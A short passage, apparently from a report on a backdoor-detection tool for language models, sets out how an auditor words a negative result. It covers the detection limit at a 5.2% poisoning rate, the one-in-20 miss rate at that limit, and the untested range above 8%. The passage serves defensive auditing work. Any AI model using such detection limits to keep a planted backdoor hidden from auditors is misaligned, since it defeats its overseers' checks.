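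The wording of a negative result should follow from these entries. An auditor who runs this tool on a model of the same family and gets no alarm can write: "We detected no backdoor of the tested kind. Any such backdoor is probably below the detection limit, a poisoning rate of 5.2%." The auditor should not write that the model has no backdoors. "Probably" is needed because the tool misses one backdoor in 20 at the limit, and because nobody tested it above 8%. The auditor should report the detection limit as unknown for a model of another family or a kind of flaw that nobody has planted.
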